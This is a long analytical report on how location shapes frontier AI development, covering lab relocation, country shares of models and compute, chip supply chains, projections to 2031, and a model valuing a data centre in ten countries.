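# How Far Frontier AI Development Depends on Location: Compute, Talent, Capital, Regulation and Defence Spending

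## Where an AI lab is located, and how to test an input's dependence on place

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of a given time, and also the work of building them. A handful of companies do that work, nearly all of them in the United States (such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) or China (such as Alibaba and Moonshot). A lab is such a company, or the division of a larger company that builds the models. Whether a lab could do the same work from another country matters to any government that hopes to regulate, keep or attract it. The answer depends on which of the lab's needs one looks at.

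### What a lab does and what it needs

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) divides a model's life into development and deployment. Development begins with design, when researchers choose the network's structure, the data it will learn from and the training method. In training, computers run huge quantities of text and images through the network and adjust the weights a little at a time until its predictions improve. Engineers measure this work in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. The total grows with the number of weights, the volume of data and the number of times the training repeats that data. Further rounds of training then shape how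 the model behaves, for example by having people rate its answers. In deployment, the lab runs the trained model, a process called inference, often with many copies serving different customers at once.

All this takes data, algorithms and compute, and people who know how to combine them. Compute is the processing power of the specialised chips that train and run the models. For training, labs usually pack the chips into a few very large data centres, because sending results back and forth over long distances wastes time. The need for people is easier to underrate. The Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, came out of Google in 2017. Its inventors had a new idea but, as Sastry and colleagues point out, only about as much data and compute as earlier researchers.

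Google has told investors to expect capital spending of up to $205 billion in 2026, according to The Next Web's *Google just moved its AI crown from London to California*. That figure covers the whole company, but it indicates the scale of spending a lab's owner now has to consider.

### Why the country matters

A jurisdiction is a territory whose government can make and enforce rules on a lab. The most common use of that power is regulation, which can vary within a country, so knowing which country a lab is in may not be enough to know its rules. *Techno-Federalism* (Wu, 2025) reports that in the United States the states lead in regulating AI while the federal government plays a limited part; in China authority is more central, though local governments carry out national policy and experiment with their own. An American lab could therefore change some of the rules it faces by moving from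 California to Texas.

A government can also take over a lab. Anton Leicht, in *Locked Down*, argues that states have repeatedly absorbed powerful technologies once they mattered to security, from tanks and missiles to supercomputers, and that frontier AI is now putting pressure on their monopoly of force. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that labs already classify their strongest models as high-risk capabilities that need monitoring and restricted access, and that this brings company control close to state control. The comparison with tanks and missiles is loose, because armies were their main customers from the start, whereas AI labs built their businesses by selling to the public. A state that seized a lab would therefore also be seizing a consumer business. To commandeer a lab, a government would still need the lab's people and machines within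 reach.

The third power is to cut the work off, which the United States did in June 2026 through an export control. An export control is a legal power to forbid or license the transfer of goods, software or know-how to other countries or to foreign nationals. On 12 June, Anthropic announced that the Department of Commerce had ordered it by letter to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Hendrix, 2026, *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*). The order applied both inside the United States and abroad, and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic complied by switching both models off for every customer. It has since released a newer model in the line, Fable 5.2, to the public.

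### One lab with several addresses

An AI lab seldom has a single location, as Google DeepMind, which builds the Gemini models, shows. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind as a London start-up in 2010, and Google bought it in January 2014 for about $500 million, according to *The Crisis Appointment* (2025), a profile of the lab's present head. For years afterwards, Hassabis ran it from London, some 5,000 miles from Google's headquarters. Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026) reported that in August 2026 he gave up day-to-day control to Koray Kavukcuoglu, who works in California, and that staff in London asked whether power was leaving the city for good.

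| Part of the lab | Google DeepMind's location | What the host government can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Legal control | A British company with an American parent since 2014 | Ownership, and orders to the board |
| Leadership | London, then California from August 2026 | The people who take the decisions |
| Researchers | London, California and smaller offices elsewhere | Visas, employment and know-how |
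| Compute | Google's data centres, most of them in the United States | Chips, buildings and electricity |
| Investors | Shareholders around the world, through a New York listing | Rules on raising money and on foreign ownership |

Britain and the United States can each reasonably claim that DeepMind is located there, but on different grounds, and the American claim is stronger. Britain has many of the researchers, while the United States has the parent company, the leadership and most of the computers.

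Strictly defined, relocation is the transfer of a lab's legal control, leadership, core research and main compute to another jurisdiction. The definition excludes investors because they can live anywhere. By this standard, Google's reshuffle of August 2026 was not a relocation, because it moved the leadership but left a large body of researchers in London. But DeepMind's history also suggests that a lab can relocate in stages. Legal control passed to the United States in 2014 while the staff stayed where they were, and the leadership followed twelve years later. If the core research moved too, a British lab would have become an American one with no single date of departure.

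Opening a foreign office or using an overseas data centre is more common than relocating, and falls well short of it. OpenAI and Anthropic both have offices in London and Tokyo, which let them hire and sell there, while control stays in San Francisco. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast on AI policy, Leicht proposed a deal he calls "compute-for-access". Middle-sized powers would build data centres for the leading American labs, which are short of capacity for inference, and receive assured access to the best models in return. A country that made this deal would gain some bargaining power from its hold on some buildings and chips, but the lab would remain American and the country would have no say over what the lab trains next.

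### An early argument that a lab might leave

Few people had written about full relocation when Zach Stein-Perlman, then an undergraduate, posted a short note, *Maybe AI Will Happen Outside US/China*. He called it a brainstorm and said he did not think the outcome likely. He most probably wrote it in the second half of September 2021. In the list of his posts, it comes directly after *Great Power Conflict* (2021), which he published on 15 September. It also mentions a recent tweet by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky about AI having little economic effect before it becomes superintelligent, and a commenter on *Heretical Thoughts on AI by Eli Dourado* dates a Yudkowsky tweet on that theme to 15 September. The date matters for how one reads the note because ChatGPT was still more than a year away.

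Stein-Perlman saw two ways for important AI development to end up outside the leading states. Another country's own programme might grow, or an already strong company might move out of the United States. He thought the second more likely, and gave two reasons why a company might want to move.

The first reason was fear of expropriation. A state can largely take what a company owns within its territory, unless it has contracted not to. A company that expected this could obtain legal protection from another state, ship its hardware there, and perhaps move its headquarters and staff too. The second reason was regulation, where he distinguished rules on using AI from rules on developing it. He expected American law to leave most uses alone, including trading, business analysis and chatbots, so a lab would have little reason to leave. If the United States restricted development itself, which he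 thought unlikely, companies would look for ways around the restrictions, such as relocating. His 2023 post, *Cruxes on US lead for some domestic AI regulation*, adds that a rule requiring only what the leading labs already do will not slow them down. Such a rule would give them no reason to relocate.

His impression was that large American companies could mostly leave and large Chinese ones could not, though he said he did not know enough law to be confident. The American half of that guess now looks wrong. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that export controls and emergency economic powers would let a president stop them from leaving.

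Legal questions aside, the expropriation story has a practical problem. The company has to move its hardware before the state acts, but hardware is slow to move and hard to hide, and a government considering seizing a lab has good reason to watch for shipments. Shipping chips abroad might therefore provoke the seizure the lab feared. The larger gap is that the note gives two motives for leaving but has almost nothing on what a lab would lose by leaving. If that loss is big enough, a company that dislikes its government may stay for decades.

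### Four questions to ask of any input

An input is anything that affects a lab's ability to build frontier models. Its location sensitivity is how much of the input, or of its benefit, a lab would lose by working from another country. Four questions reduce this to things one can look up or estimate.

1. **How much do its price and quality vary between countries?** If an input costs the same and works as well everywhere, a lab can leave its present supply behind and buy again on arrival.
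2. **Can a lab use it from afar?** DeepMind's researchers in London have long worked on Google chips that sit mostly in other countries. Where distance does no harm, a lab can move its staff and keep the input where it is.
3. **How long would it take to rebuild elsewhere?** Money can replace nearly anything eventually. But the leading labs now bring out new models several times a year, and one that waits two years for a building will have fallen several models behind.
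4. **Can a government withhold it?** The home government may forbid the input to leave. A foreign government that controls some step in the supply may also refuse to deliver to the new address.

The inputs differ sharply on the last question. Sastry and colleagues call compute "excludable", meaning that whoever controls the chips can shut others out, because chips are physical objects and only a few firms can carry out several of the key steps in making them. Data, algorithms and trained models are files, so anyone who has a copy can make another, and taking them back is close to impossible. Data and algorithms therefore do little by themselves to tie a lab to a place. Its researchers' unpublished knowledge can do so, but that belongs under talent.

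Data labelling shows why the answers have to be read together. Labs pay people to write sample answers, tag images and grade what a model produces. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that this was a $5 billion market in 2023, with much of the work going to developing countries because wages there are lower. On the first question alone, labelling looks very sensitive to place, because its price differs enormously between countries. But the labellers work over the internet, a contractor can recruit new ones fairly quickly, and so many countries supply them that no single government could cut a lab off. A lab that moved from San Francisco to Toronto could keep using the same labellers in Nairobi, so the price gap has almost no bearing on where the lab is located.

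An input at the other extreme would be far better or cheaper in one country, useless at a distance, slow to replace and under one government's control. Most inputs fall somewhere in between, but government control can tie a lab to a country even when the other three factors are weak. A lab might be able to rebuild an input cheaply in a month and still be unable to leave, if the law forbids the lab to export it and nobody else is allowed to sell the lab a replacement.

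A lab uses compute, talent and capital, and can shop around for more of each. Regulation and defence spending are conditions that a state sets, so the four questions have to be adapted to them. For regulation, the "price" is the expense and delay of complying, and whether a lab can use it "from afar" depends on which activity a rule covers. A rule on development applies where a lab trains its models, so the lab may be able to escape it by leaving. A rule on sales applies where the customers are, so a lab that left America but still sold to Americans would have to obey it. For defence spending, the questions are whether a ministry would buy from a lab based abroad, and how long a newcomer would need to earn a new government's trust. There is little doubt that a state can withhold favourable regulation or defence spending, since it can change the conditions it sets, sometimes overnight and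 even if no one has moved.

These conditions also affect the other inputs. The June 2026 order to Anthropic was regulation, but one of its immediate effects was to cut off some of the company's staff from the models they worked on, which is a loss of talent. Visa rules and limits on foreign investment work similarly. Comparisons of the inputs should count each measure only once. If an export control on chips is counted as evidence that compute depends on place, counting it again under regulation would overstate how much regulation ties AI development to a location.

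## Measuring and projecting each country's share of frontier AI

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, counted 164 frontier models for 2025, of which Chinese organisations released 79 and American organisations 68. *Geopolitics of AI*, a data page from the research group Epoch AI, puts 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China. Both figures can be correct, because a count of models gives small and large models equal weight, and a chip in Texas may run a Chinese model. Whether a country is gaining or losing frontier AI therefore depends partly on the measure used, and a government that relies on the wrong one could respond to a loss that hasn't happened or miss a lab's departure.

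### Counting models

Most tallies of models by country draw on Epoch AI's databases, but they use different lists. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* uses "notable" models, which Epoch AI's staff pick by hand because they advanced the state of the art, had historical importance or drew many citations. It lists 95 for 2025: 50 American, 30 Chinese, 5 South Korean, one each from Britain, France, Canada and Hong Kong, and a few from elsewhere or of unclear origin. Akimitsu, an economist at the State University of New York, uses a list about 70% longer, also drawn from Epoch AI's data, in which China ranks first.

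The order of the two countries therefore depends on how far below the frontier the list extends. Only a handful of companies work at the frontier, so a list of 164 models from one year must include models well below it. Companies also differ in how many versions they release. The AI Index lists 19 models from OpenAI in 2025, 11 from Alibaba, 7 from Anthropic and 3 from Moonshot, but this doesn't mean OpenAI was nearly three times as important as Anthropic.

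Assigning models to countries is also difficult. The AI Index credits a model to every country where at least one of its authors has an institution, so a single model can add to two or three countries' totals. Google DeepMind has researchers in London and a parent company in California. The index lists one notable model for Britain in 2025 and twelve for Google, which includes DeepMind's work, so it evidently counts the Gemini models as American. The same double counting can affect Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019*, which includes any model that took more than 10²³ operations to train. That threshold corresponds to a training cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, which is very low when the leading companies spend billions.

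Counts for past years also change, because Epoch AI keeps adding older models to the database long after a year has ended. Comparing a new count with last year's published one may therefore show growth where there was a decline. The 2026 AI Index found that releases fell in every major region between 2024 and 2025, and its chart now has 98 models for 2024. *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal's essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, gives 40 notable models for the United States in 2024, 15 for China and 3 for Europe. Comparing those counts with the 2025 figures would make it look as though China had doubled its output.

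### Training compute and the gap in months

Adding up the compute that each country's developers used for training would give large models more weight. American models lead on this measure, according to the AI Index, though it warns that nobody can fully substantiate the comparison for recent years. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish the necessary details. Epoch AI estimates the missing values from the hardware and how long it ran, or from the size of the network and its data. If neither is possible, it infers the compute from the model's benchmark results, using models whose compute it knows. That last method is circular when used to test whether compute explains a country's lead, because it assumes that better models used more. The measure also penalises efficiency, since a lab that learns to train an equally good model with half the compute loses half its weight.

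Another approach measures how many months one country's best model trails another's, rather than inputs. This requires a common scale, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. China's gap with the United States, for example, is the time since an American model first reached the score of today's best Chinese model. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set the record on this index in November 2026 with 174 points, five more than the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

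A gap in months is easy to grasp, and it suits a government that wants to know how long a lead would last. But it also depends on how fast scores are rising. Bogaart and colleagues note that the leading scores have climbed faster since late 2024, when labs began training models to reason at length before answering. A country that stays ten points behind is therefore fewer months behind than it used to be. Small differences in score may also mean little. Epoch AI, for example, gives Astra only a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. The gap also doesn't measure quantity. A country with one excellent lab does as well as a country with ten, and a lab could move to another country without changing the gap, as long as an equally good lab remained in the country it left.

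### Where the chips are

Epoch AI has located the world's AI chips in two ways. The older method lists clusters, which are groups of chips wired together to work on one job, and uses press reports and company statements to record each one's chips, owner, power supply and country. Epoch AI calculated that in May 2025 the United States held about three-quarters of the performance of these clusters and China 15%. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used the same data, treats the Chinese figure as a lower bound because it covers only verified systems. The newer method, which produced the 72% and 10%, combines customs records with estimates of what countries make at home. It can count chips in data centres that nobody has found, but it depends on traders declaring shipments honestly. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) reports that China recorded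 $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

Counting data centres is much cruder. The AI Index reports 5,427 in the United States, over ten times as many as in any other country, but most of them do nothing related to frontier AI and their sizes vary enormously. Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, and Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, would each count as one, although Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's has 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's.

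Even when every chip is accounted for, a country's share of compute depends on the unit used. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, which expresses different chips as a number of Nvidia H100 chips of equal processing power. Epoch AI bases it on each chip's highest rated speed at 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision kind that AI work often uses. The alternative is electrical power, in gigawatts. Chinese chips need more electricity for the same work, so China's share is larger when measured by power. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, an appendix to a scenario about Europe's future in AI, gives China 11.5% of the world's AI compute by power and about 5% in H100-equivalents. Rated speed is also an incomplete measure of what chips can do, because they differ in their memory and in how quickly they exchange data. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity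 for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its raw compute grew 2.6-fold.

Smuggling is probably the largest source of error in the Chinese figure. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but many have gone there anyway, so a chip recorded as being in Malaysia may be in use in Shenzhen. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of all the compute in China.

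Epoch AI's figures imply that China had obtained about 1.2 million H100-equivalents legally or from its own factories, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts worldwide sales up to then at roughly 20 million. Adding smuggled chips brings China's share to about 7% with the lowest estimate of smuggling, 9% with the median and 14% with the highest. The customs-based estimate of 10% falls within that range. The 5% estimate, which comes from data on chip owners, may be lower partly because it misses smuggled chips. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China, not far below the 1.9 GW that OpenAI had at the end of 2025. This uncertainty doesn't threaten the American lead, but a change of two or three points in China's share from one year to the next might only reflect better detection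 of smuggling.

### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Hyperscalers are the largest owners of data centres. Epoch AI calculates that five American hyperscalers, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Their share is close to the 72% of compute located in the United States, but this is largely a coincidence, since American companies also own data centres abroad and other firms own chips in the United States.

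Ownership and location can differ widely in other parts of the AI industry. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) divide the supply chain into 137 positions and record each country's positions both by where companies have their headquarters and by where the work takes place. Switzerland has nine positions through its companies but only one through production on its territory, while Vietnam has one through its companies and four on its territory. Liu and Turobov add that neither link is enough to give a government control. This matters to a lab that might move, because the American government can give Microsoft orders about a data centre in Norway while Norway can cut off the data centre's electricity.

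Chip ownership also doesn't show who uses the chips. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) notes that most frontier labs do not own the chips they train on. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, and in 2026 Anthropic rented a whole data centre of about 300,000 H100-equivalents from its competitor xAI. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30%, and the total including the labs inside Google and Meta was probably under half. The rest was used to recommend videos, run smaller models and serve cloud customers.

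A country's share of all AI compute may therefore be a poor guide to its share of frontier compute. The five labs with the most compute are all American, which suggests that the American share of frontier compute is well above 72%. OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. China's total was about 1.9 million, based on Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling, and was divided among many companies.

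Even the world total is uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* covers only chips designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, which leaves out smaller Chinese designers. New chips also take weeks or months to install. Epoch AI estimates that between 12 and 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running. A country that bought most of its chips recently, or that struggles to connect them to the grid, will have a smaller share of working compute than of sales.

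### Revenue and the use of open-weight models

Revenue shows whose models people will pay for. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. This comparison favours China because it counts six Chinese companies against two American ones and leaves out Google. But revenue understates the influence of Chinese labs, which give away many of their best models and earn some of their money indirectly, through cloud services and advertising. Revenue can also change faster than any other measure. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026.

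Open-weight models need a separate measure because their trained parameters are published, so anyone can run them anywhere. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 of them on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing such models. Total downloads of Chinese models had overtaken those of American models by August 2025, and by March 2026 the lead was more than 400 million. Downloads are an imperfect measure of use, because one company's automated systems may fetch the same file thousands of times while another company downloads it once and serves a million people. Akimitsu measured use more directly with data from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many different models. In July 2026, Chinese open-weight models handled about 66% of its traffic and American developers' models 33%. However, OpenRouter's users tend to be programmers comparing prices,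 and its data exclude use under direct contracts with developers, such as a bank's contract with Anthropic.

Chinese models can also be heavily used without the computing taking place in China. Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American leadership in chips and cloud services gives Chinese models a platform to spread. A request to a Chinese model may run on an Nvidia chip in an American company's data centre. The compute is then American by location and ownership, although the model's developer is Chinese.

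Dividing each American figure by the Chinese one shows how far the measures disagree.

| Measure | American figure divided by Chinese | Main distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic on OpenRouter, July 2026 | 0.5 | One service, with price-conscious users |
| Longer list of frontier models, 2025 | 0.9 | Includes many models below the frontier |
| Notable models, 2025 | 1.7 | Hand-picked, and still growing after the year ends |
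| Performance of known clusters, May 2025 | 5 | Misses unverified Chinese clusters |
| Compute by destination, since 2022 | 7 | Smuggling and false customs records |
| Revenue of leading AI firms, 2026 | about 10 | Ignores models given away free |

The American lead is larger on measures that are closer to what it takes to build the next frontier model. China does best on measures that count existing cheap or free models. Compute deserves the most weight in judging where frontier development happens, ideally the compute that frontier labs use rather than all systems with AI chips. Model counts and downloads are better guides to how widely a country's AI has spread.

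### How the shares have changed

Before the AI boom, governments and universities owned most of the world's supercomputers, and Germany, Japan and France were among the leaders. Those three countries are now marginal in Epoch AI's data on AI clusters. This could happen without any cut in their own capacity because large technology companies, most of them American, began buying chips on a scale that no public laboratory could match. The Federal Reserve finds that the United States and China drove a massive expansion in 2024, and that the United States pulled further ahead in the first half of 2025.

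Europe's share of AI compute has continued to fall. Europe 2031 puts it at about 5% in 2026, down from the 6% or 7% that analysts reported for early 2025. It also estimates that the world's capacity, measured in gigawatts, is growing about 2.2-fold a year. If both estimates are right, Europe's capacity still grew by roughly 70% in a year.

Akimitsu traces the growing dominance of two countries with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which competition authorities use to judge whether a few firms control a market. The index is the sum of the squares of each participant's percentage share. A single country with all the models would score 10,000, two equal countries 5,000 and ten equal countries 1,000. By the nationality of developers, the index was about 2,977 in 2023, equivalent to between three and four equal countries. For 2025, the Chinese and American shares of 48% and 41% alone give a score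 of about 4,000. By individual developer, the index was only about 490, equivalent to about twenty equal companies, so there is plenty of competition among labs, but nearly all of it takes place inside two countries.

The latest value, 5,539 for 2026, is weak evidence because it rests on 23 models released up to July. It is consistent with a split of 16, 6 and 1 among three countries. With that split, three more models from the second country would have lowered the score to 5,000. Akimitsu calls the figure provisional, and the rise between 2023 and 2025 is stronger evidence.

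A trend also has to be measured the same way each time. The American shares of three-quarters of cluster performance in May 2025 and 72% of compute since 2022 aren't evidence of a small decline, because the first comes from a list of known clusters and the second from trade records.

### Four ways a share can change

The first way a country's share can fall is for rivals to grow faster, even if nothing leaves the country, as Europe's experience shows. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, so a country that doubled its own stock that year would have lost a third of its share. In China, Huawei has replaced Nvidia as the largest source of new AI compute, at least by rated speed, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. This was mainly because official Nvidia exports had paused, so Huawei's larger share of the Chinese market does not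 show that China was gaining on the United States.

New labs may also appear elsewhere. Researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral in Paris in 2023, and Sakana AI started in Tokyo the same year. More recently, Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, chose Paris for AMI Labs, and David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, set up Ineffable Intelligence in London. These well-known researchers could have gone to San Francisco. But such labs have barely affected the statistics so far. France and Britain each had one notable model in 2025, while South Korea had five, mostly from LG AI Research, a branch of an old industrial conglomerate.

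A start-up abroad may not do much for its country's compute either, because it can rent chips from an American cloud company. One exception is a campus planned in France for around 2028, with Mistral as its listed user and about 500,000 chips, equivalent to some 1.3 million H100s. The campus would have been enormous in 2025, but it will hold less than 1% of the world's AI compute if the total only doubles each year until it opens, which is much slower than the recent pace.

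Existing labs can place work abroad without moving. Epoch AI's list of planned clusters includes a 1 GW site in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI, part of a 5 GW campus that the Emirati company G42 is building with American partners. When such a site opens, the Gulf's share of compute by location rises, but the lab's models and revenue still count as American.

The measures would diverge most if a lab relocated. If OpenAI had been a foreign company throughout 2025, the US total would have excluded OpenAI's 19 notable models and been about 31, one more than China's. The US share of revenue would also have fallen abruptly. But the location and ownership of chips might not have changed on the day of the move, because OpenAI rents its compute from companies that would have stayed in the United States. A sudden fall in a country's models with no change in its chips would therefore suggest that a lab had relocated,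 or at least changed its legal address, while a slow fall in the country's share of chips usually has a more ordinary cause.

### A worked projection

Projecting a country's share of compute requires separating the stock, which is all the compute installed so far, from the flow, which is the compute added in a given period. When the stock is growing quickly, a country's current share soon stops mattering, because most of the chips that will be in use later have not been made yet.

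If the United States held 72% of the world's AI computing capacity but received only half of each year's additions from now on, its share would fall to 57% after one year and 52% after two. This assumes that capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, the average since 2022 according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. If today's capacity is 100 units, 72 of them are American. After a year the total is 330, so the world has added 230 units and the United States has received 115 of them, bringing it to 187. After the second year the total is 1,089 and the United States has about 567.

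The general formula, if nobody retires any chips, is:

share after *n* years = *a* + (*s* − *a*) / *g*ⁿ

Here *s* is the country's share of the stock at the start, *a* is its share of additions and *g* is the factor by which the stock grows each year. The gap between the country's share of the stock and its share of additions shrinks by a factor of *g* every year. In this example, the American share would never fall below 50%, but most of the decline towards 50% would happen within a year.

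The 3.3-fold annual growth rate may now be too high. Epoch AI's *AI chips* gives a 2.6-fold increase for the latest year, and *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) finds that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at that pace, the stock will eventually grow at the same rate. With 2.5-fold growth, the American share falls to 59% after one year and 54% after two, so the result barely changes.

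The projection depends mainly on the United States' assumed share of additions, and 50% is a drastic assumption. If the world's stock grew 3.3-fold in a year from 20 million H100-equivalents, it would gain 46 million. Other countries would have to install half of that, 23 million, which is more AI compute than the whole world had accumulated by the end of 2025. They would need buildings, electricity and suppliers to sell them the chips. If the United States took 60% of additions instead, it would still hold 61% of the stock after two years.

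The example shows how quickly a country can lose a lead in compute. The United States' share could fall by twenty percentage points in two years without a single chip or lab leaving the country. The same arithmetic also works in its favour, because its rivals have to keep building to hold their own shares.

### Forecasts to 2031

Europe 2031 makes the most explicit forecast. It projects that the world's AI data centres will grow from about 30 GW at the start of 2026 to around 370 GW by 2031. The United States would then have a little under 70%, China about 15%, Europe about 5% and everyone else about 11%. In an alternative version, where Europe makes a determined effort, Europe would have 15%. Most of that gain would come from the United States, whose share would be about nine points lower, at roughly 60%, but still well above the 52% in the worked example.

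Since the stock of compute is forecast to grow about twelvefold by 2031, more than nine-tenths of the 2031 total has yet to be built. The forecast American share of just under 70% is therefore close to an assumption that the United States will keep taking that share of additions. Europe 2031 estimates the other regions' compute and assigns the remainder to the United States, rather than deriving the American figure from building plans. If the world total were only 300 GW, with Europe still at 21 GW, the rest of the world at 41 GW and China at 15% of the total, the American share would be about 64%.

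The estimates for the other regions vary in quality. For Europe, the group listed known and announced AI data centres and assumed that companies will build most of them. For the rest of the world, it added up large announcements in six countries, including the United Arab Emirates and Brazil, and got almost 24 GW. But the forecast gives the rest of the world 11% of 370 GW, or about 41 GW, so over 40% of that capacity has to come from smaller projects or from plans nobody has announced. Announcements are also weak evidence. Epoch AI's data on planned clusters includes a rumoured Meta campus that the compilers mark as unlikely, and they describe many of the dates and chip numbers as rough guesses.

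China's forecast 15% share looks doubtful. It would require China to grow from about 3.5 GW to 55 GW, a sixteenfold increase. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that this could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot buy foreign memory chips. China could still reach 15% by importing chips or by running many inefficient ones, because the forecast measures gigawatts. At today's ratio between the two units, 15% of the world's power would be only about 6.5% of its H100-equivalents. American policy could raise or lower China's share. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, from December 2026, describes one path in which Washington bargains with Beijing over chip controls and another in which it enforces them strictly, and rates an outcome in between as more likely than either.

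The Federal Reserve has charted planned clusters up to 2030, also using Epoch AI's data. It expects the United States to stay ahead, with notable expansion in Asia and the Middle East. The chart supports the American figure less than it seems to, because it leaves out China for lack of information about its plans.

Timing is a problem for the more hopeful European version. Europe 2031 expects growth in the world's stock of AI compute to slow to about 1.25-fold a year by 2031, as the makers of the most advanced chip-printing machines struggle to keep up with demand. It also expects most of Europe's extra capacity to open in 2030 and 2031, because large data centres take years to build. Shares are hard to change when the stock grows slowly. If Europe had 8% at the end of 2030 and wanted 15% a year later, it would need about 43% of all the AI compute installed worldwide that year. The target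 would be much easier to reach with an earlier start, while the stock is still more than doubling every year, and the same applies to any country that hopes to change its share of frontier compute.

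## Compute: chips, electricity and construction time

A country needs more than money to get compute sooner. Manufacturers have to produce the chips, the US government has to allow their export to that country, and a site there needs enough electricity to run them. A country can do well on one of these and badly on another. China generates nearly two and a half times as much electricity as the United States but cannot freely buy the best chips. A company in Germany can buy the chips but may then wait years for the electricity to run them.

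### Where the chips are made

Nvidia, in California, designs most frontier AI chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes the processors with machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print circuits onto silicon. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds those machines. Each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that deliver data fast enough to keep it working. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States supply essentially all of this memory. The last step is advanced packaging, which joins the processor and its memory on a common base. TSMC also does close to 90% of this packaging.

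Akimitsu scored each of these steps on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which measures market concentration and reaches 10,000 for a monopoly. Lithography, the printing step, scores 10,000 and packaging 8,100. High-bandwidth memory scores 4,174, equivalent to between two and three equal-sized firms. Cloud computing, where labs rent their chips, scores only 1,410. Akimitsu adds that each input is such a small part of the finished product's cost that a higher price would barely change it, so the danger is that supply stops altogether.

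Chip supply gives a lab little reason to prefer one country over another. Labs building data centres in Texas or Finland wait for the same chips from the same Taiwanese factories and pay about the same for them. Moving to Taiwan wouldn't help, since TSMC's output goes to whoever ordered it and shipping costs very little compared with the value of the chips.

A war or blockade that closed the Taiwanese factories would hurt every country, though not equally. With few new chips to install, each country would keep roughly the share of compute it already had, and the United States would keep its lead, until the existing chips wore out or became obsolete. Owners normally replace chips every three to six years.

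The bottlenecks give power to the governments that can regulate them. The United States can regulate all of them, because its export law also covers many advanced chips that foreign factories make with American technology. A Taiwanese company may therefore need the US government's permission to send a Taiwanese-made chip to a third country.

### A model data centre in ten countries

Chips cost much the same everywhere, so differences between host countries must come from the rest of the data centre. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, uses a financial model to test which differences matter. The model estimates what the same data centre would be worth to its owner in Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Britain and the United States.

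The imaginary data centre draws 100 megawatts and uses Nvidia's GB200 chips. Its owner is a hyperscaler that pays for it out of its own cash. Each chip initially rents for $10 an hour and is in use 70% of the time. Revenue at full capacity is nearly $200 million a month, which implies just under 40,000 chips. The rent falls as newer chips come out, and the owner replaces the chips every four years. The data centre either runs on its own gas turbines or engines until it can join the grid, or waits for the grid, and the headline results average the two cases.

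The model values the business by adding twelve years of income after costs and taxes to its estimated worth at the end of that period, set at eight times its average yearly earnings. It discounts future amounts by about 6% a year after inflation. The result is roughly $10 billion in the United States. Changing one assumption at a time shows how much each affects the value.

| Change to the American data centre | Value lost ($ million) |
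|---|---|
| Opens 18 months late | 877 |
| Opens one year late | 543 |
| Electricity costs twice as much | 441 |
| Opens six months late | 353 |
| Typical state tax incentives disappear | 338 |
| Opens three months late | 178 |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | 172 |
| On-site turbines cost twice as much | 168 |
| Equipment no longer deductible from tax at once | 61 |
| Hot climate, with more cooling | 60 |

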